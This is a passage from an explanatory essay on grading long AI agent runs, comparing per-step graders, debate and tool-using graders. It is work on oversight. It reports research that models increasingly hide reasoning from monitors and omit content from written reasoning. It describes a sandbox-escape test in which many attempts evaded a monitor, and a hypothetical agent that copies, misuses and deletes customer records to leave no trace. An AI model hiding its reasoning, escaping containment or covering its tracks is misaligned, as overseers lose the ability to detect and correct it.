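Recording each change as it happens partly solves the problem. Im's software logs every write to the database and counts a safeguard as having run only if the log entry cites evidence, such as a particular tool call. A grader can then review a few dozen writes instead of the full conversation. But a list of writes shows only what the agent changed. To find a missing eligibility check, the grader must also know which checks should come before each write and whether the agent performed them.

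### Dividing the work, or arguing about it

A grader that checks each step separately never has to judge a whole run at once. This worked well on Mohammadi's short refund runs, but the grader's rare mistakes add up over longer runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it will raise at least one false alarm on 6% of sound six-step runs and on 87% of sound 200-step runs. A team could ignore runs with a single flag, but it would then miss runs with one serious fault.

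Developers can also divide the grading by question. In a system described by You and colleagues, each evaluator checks a different aspect of an answer and software combines their approvals. Another system rewrites informal mathematical reasoning as formal statements that other models and tools can verify. For a long ordering conversation, one grader could list everything the customer said about allergies, another could list every item in the cart, and a third could compare the lists. This would catch the two-part fault that random excerpts almost always miss, but only if someone had anticipated that allergies and cart items need to be compared.

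In a debate, two models with access to the whole record argue for opposite verdicts, and the judge reads only their arguments and quotations. The model arguing that the work failed could quote the 300 characters that show a refund of the wrong amount, and the judge would not need to read the other 199,700. If that model finds such a fault 60% of the time, the judge sees it 60% of the time instead of 6%.

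Debate might also help with missing steps, which graders often overlook. If the critic says the agent never checked eligibility, the defender can refute this by quoting the check. If the defender has the complete log and wants to win but can't produce the quotation, the judge has good reason to believe the critic. The same logic applies to Grossman's seller, except that in a debate an opponent asks for the specific information that is missing.

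But a judge that knows less than the debaters is easier to mislead. A critic could accurately quote the agent's wrong refund amount and omit the agent's correction two steps later, so the judge depends on the defender to find it. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the log but can't easily check whether it is fair. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same fault, and long transcripts may make the debaters less accurate, as they do graders.

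There is little direct evidence on how these effects balance out for long agent runs. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that debate, including a courtroom system in which models argue for the plaintiff and the defendant. It compared five agentic judges and found uneven gains, on benchmarks that mainly concern which response people prefer. The judge in such tests can see the responses, so the results don't show how well debate works when only the debaters have read the record.

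### Evidence outside the record

The table compares these methods by how the work grows with the length of a run and what they leave out of reach.

| Method | Work as runs get longer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random excerpts | Stays fixed | Most faults in one place and nearly all faults in two |
| Summaries | The summariser must read everything | Details the summariser thought unimportant |
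| Input checks | Grows, but needs no judge | Anything the log never contained |
| Grader with tools | Depends on the number of checks | State that has since changed, and anything the grader didn't think to check |
| Final-state check | Stays fixed | How the agent reached that state |
| Separate steps or questions | Grows | Faults that appear only when someone combines the parts |
| Debate | Grows for the debaters but not for the judge | Faults that both debaters miss or leave out |

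Some evidence is beyond all of these methods. An agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder, use them improperly and delete the folder. The final state would look normal, and a grader with tools would find nothing to inspect. A log of file operations would reveal the copy only if it covered that folder. Graders also can't check a sub-agent's messages if nobody saved them, or an agent's actions on an outside website that keeps its own records, unless the developer decided to record them before the run started.

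Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

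*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

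In another test, the institute let a monitor see models' actions but not their reasoning as they tried to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These figures don't show how much the missing reasoning mattered, because they include no results from a monitor that could read it. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend is reversing by itself.

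Other evidence does not exist yet when the grader has to decide. A research agent's paper may look sound until another team fails to replicate it months later, and a software change may work until traffic peaks at the end of the year. A grader can only forecast such outcomes. The developer can save the forecasts and check their calibration later, but that is too late for a training process that needs a reward today. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers suggest a partial substitute, which is to simulate the outcome and grade that. The simulation could be quite accurate for a refund, but for a research paper it would have to predict whether the result is true, which the grader already could not do.
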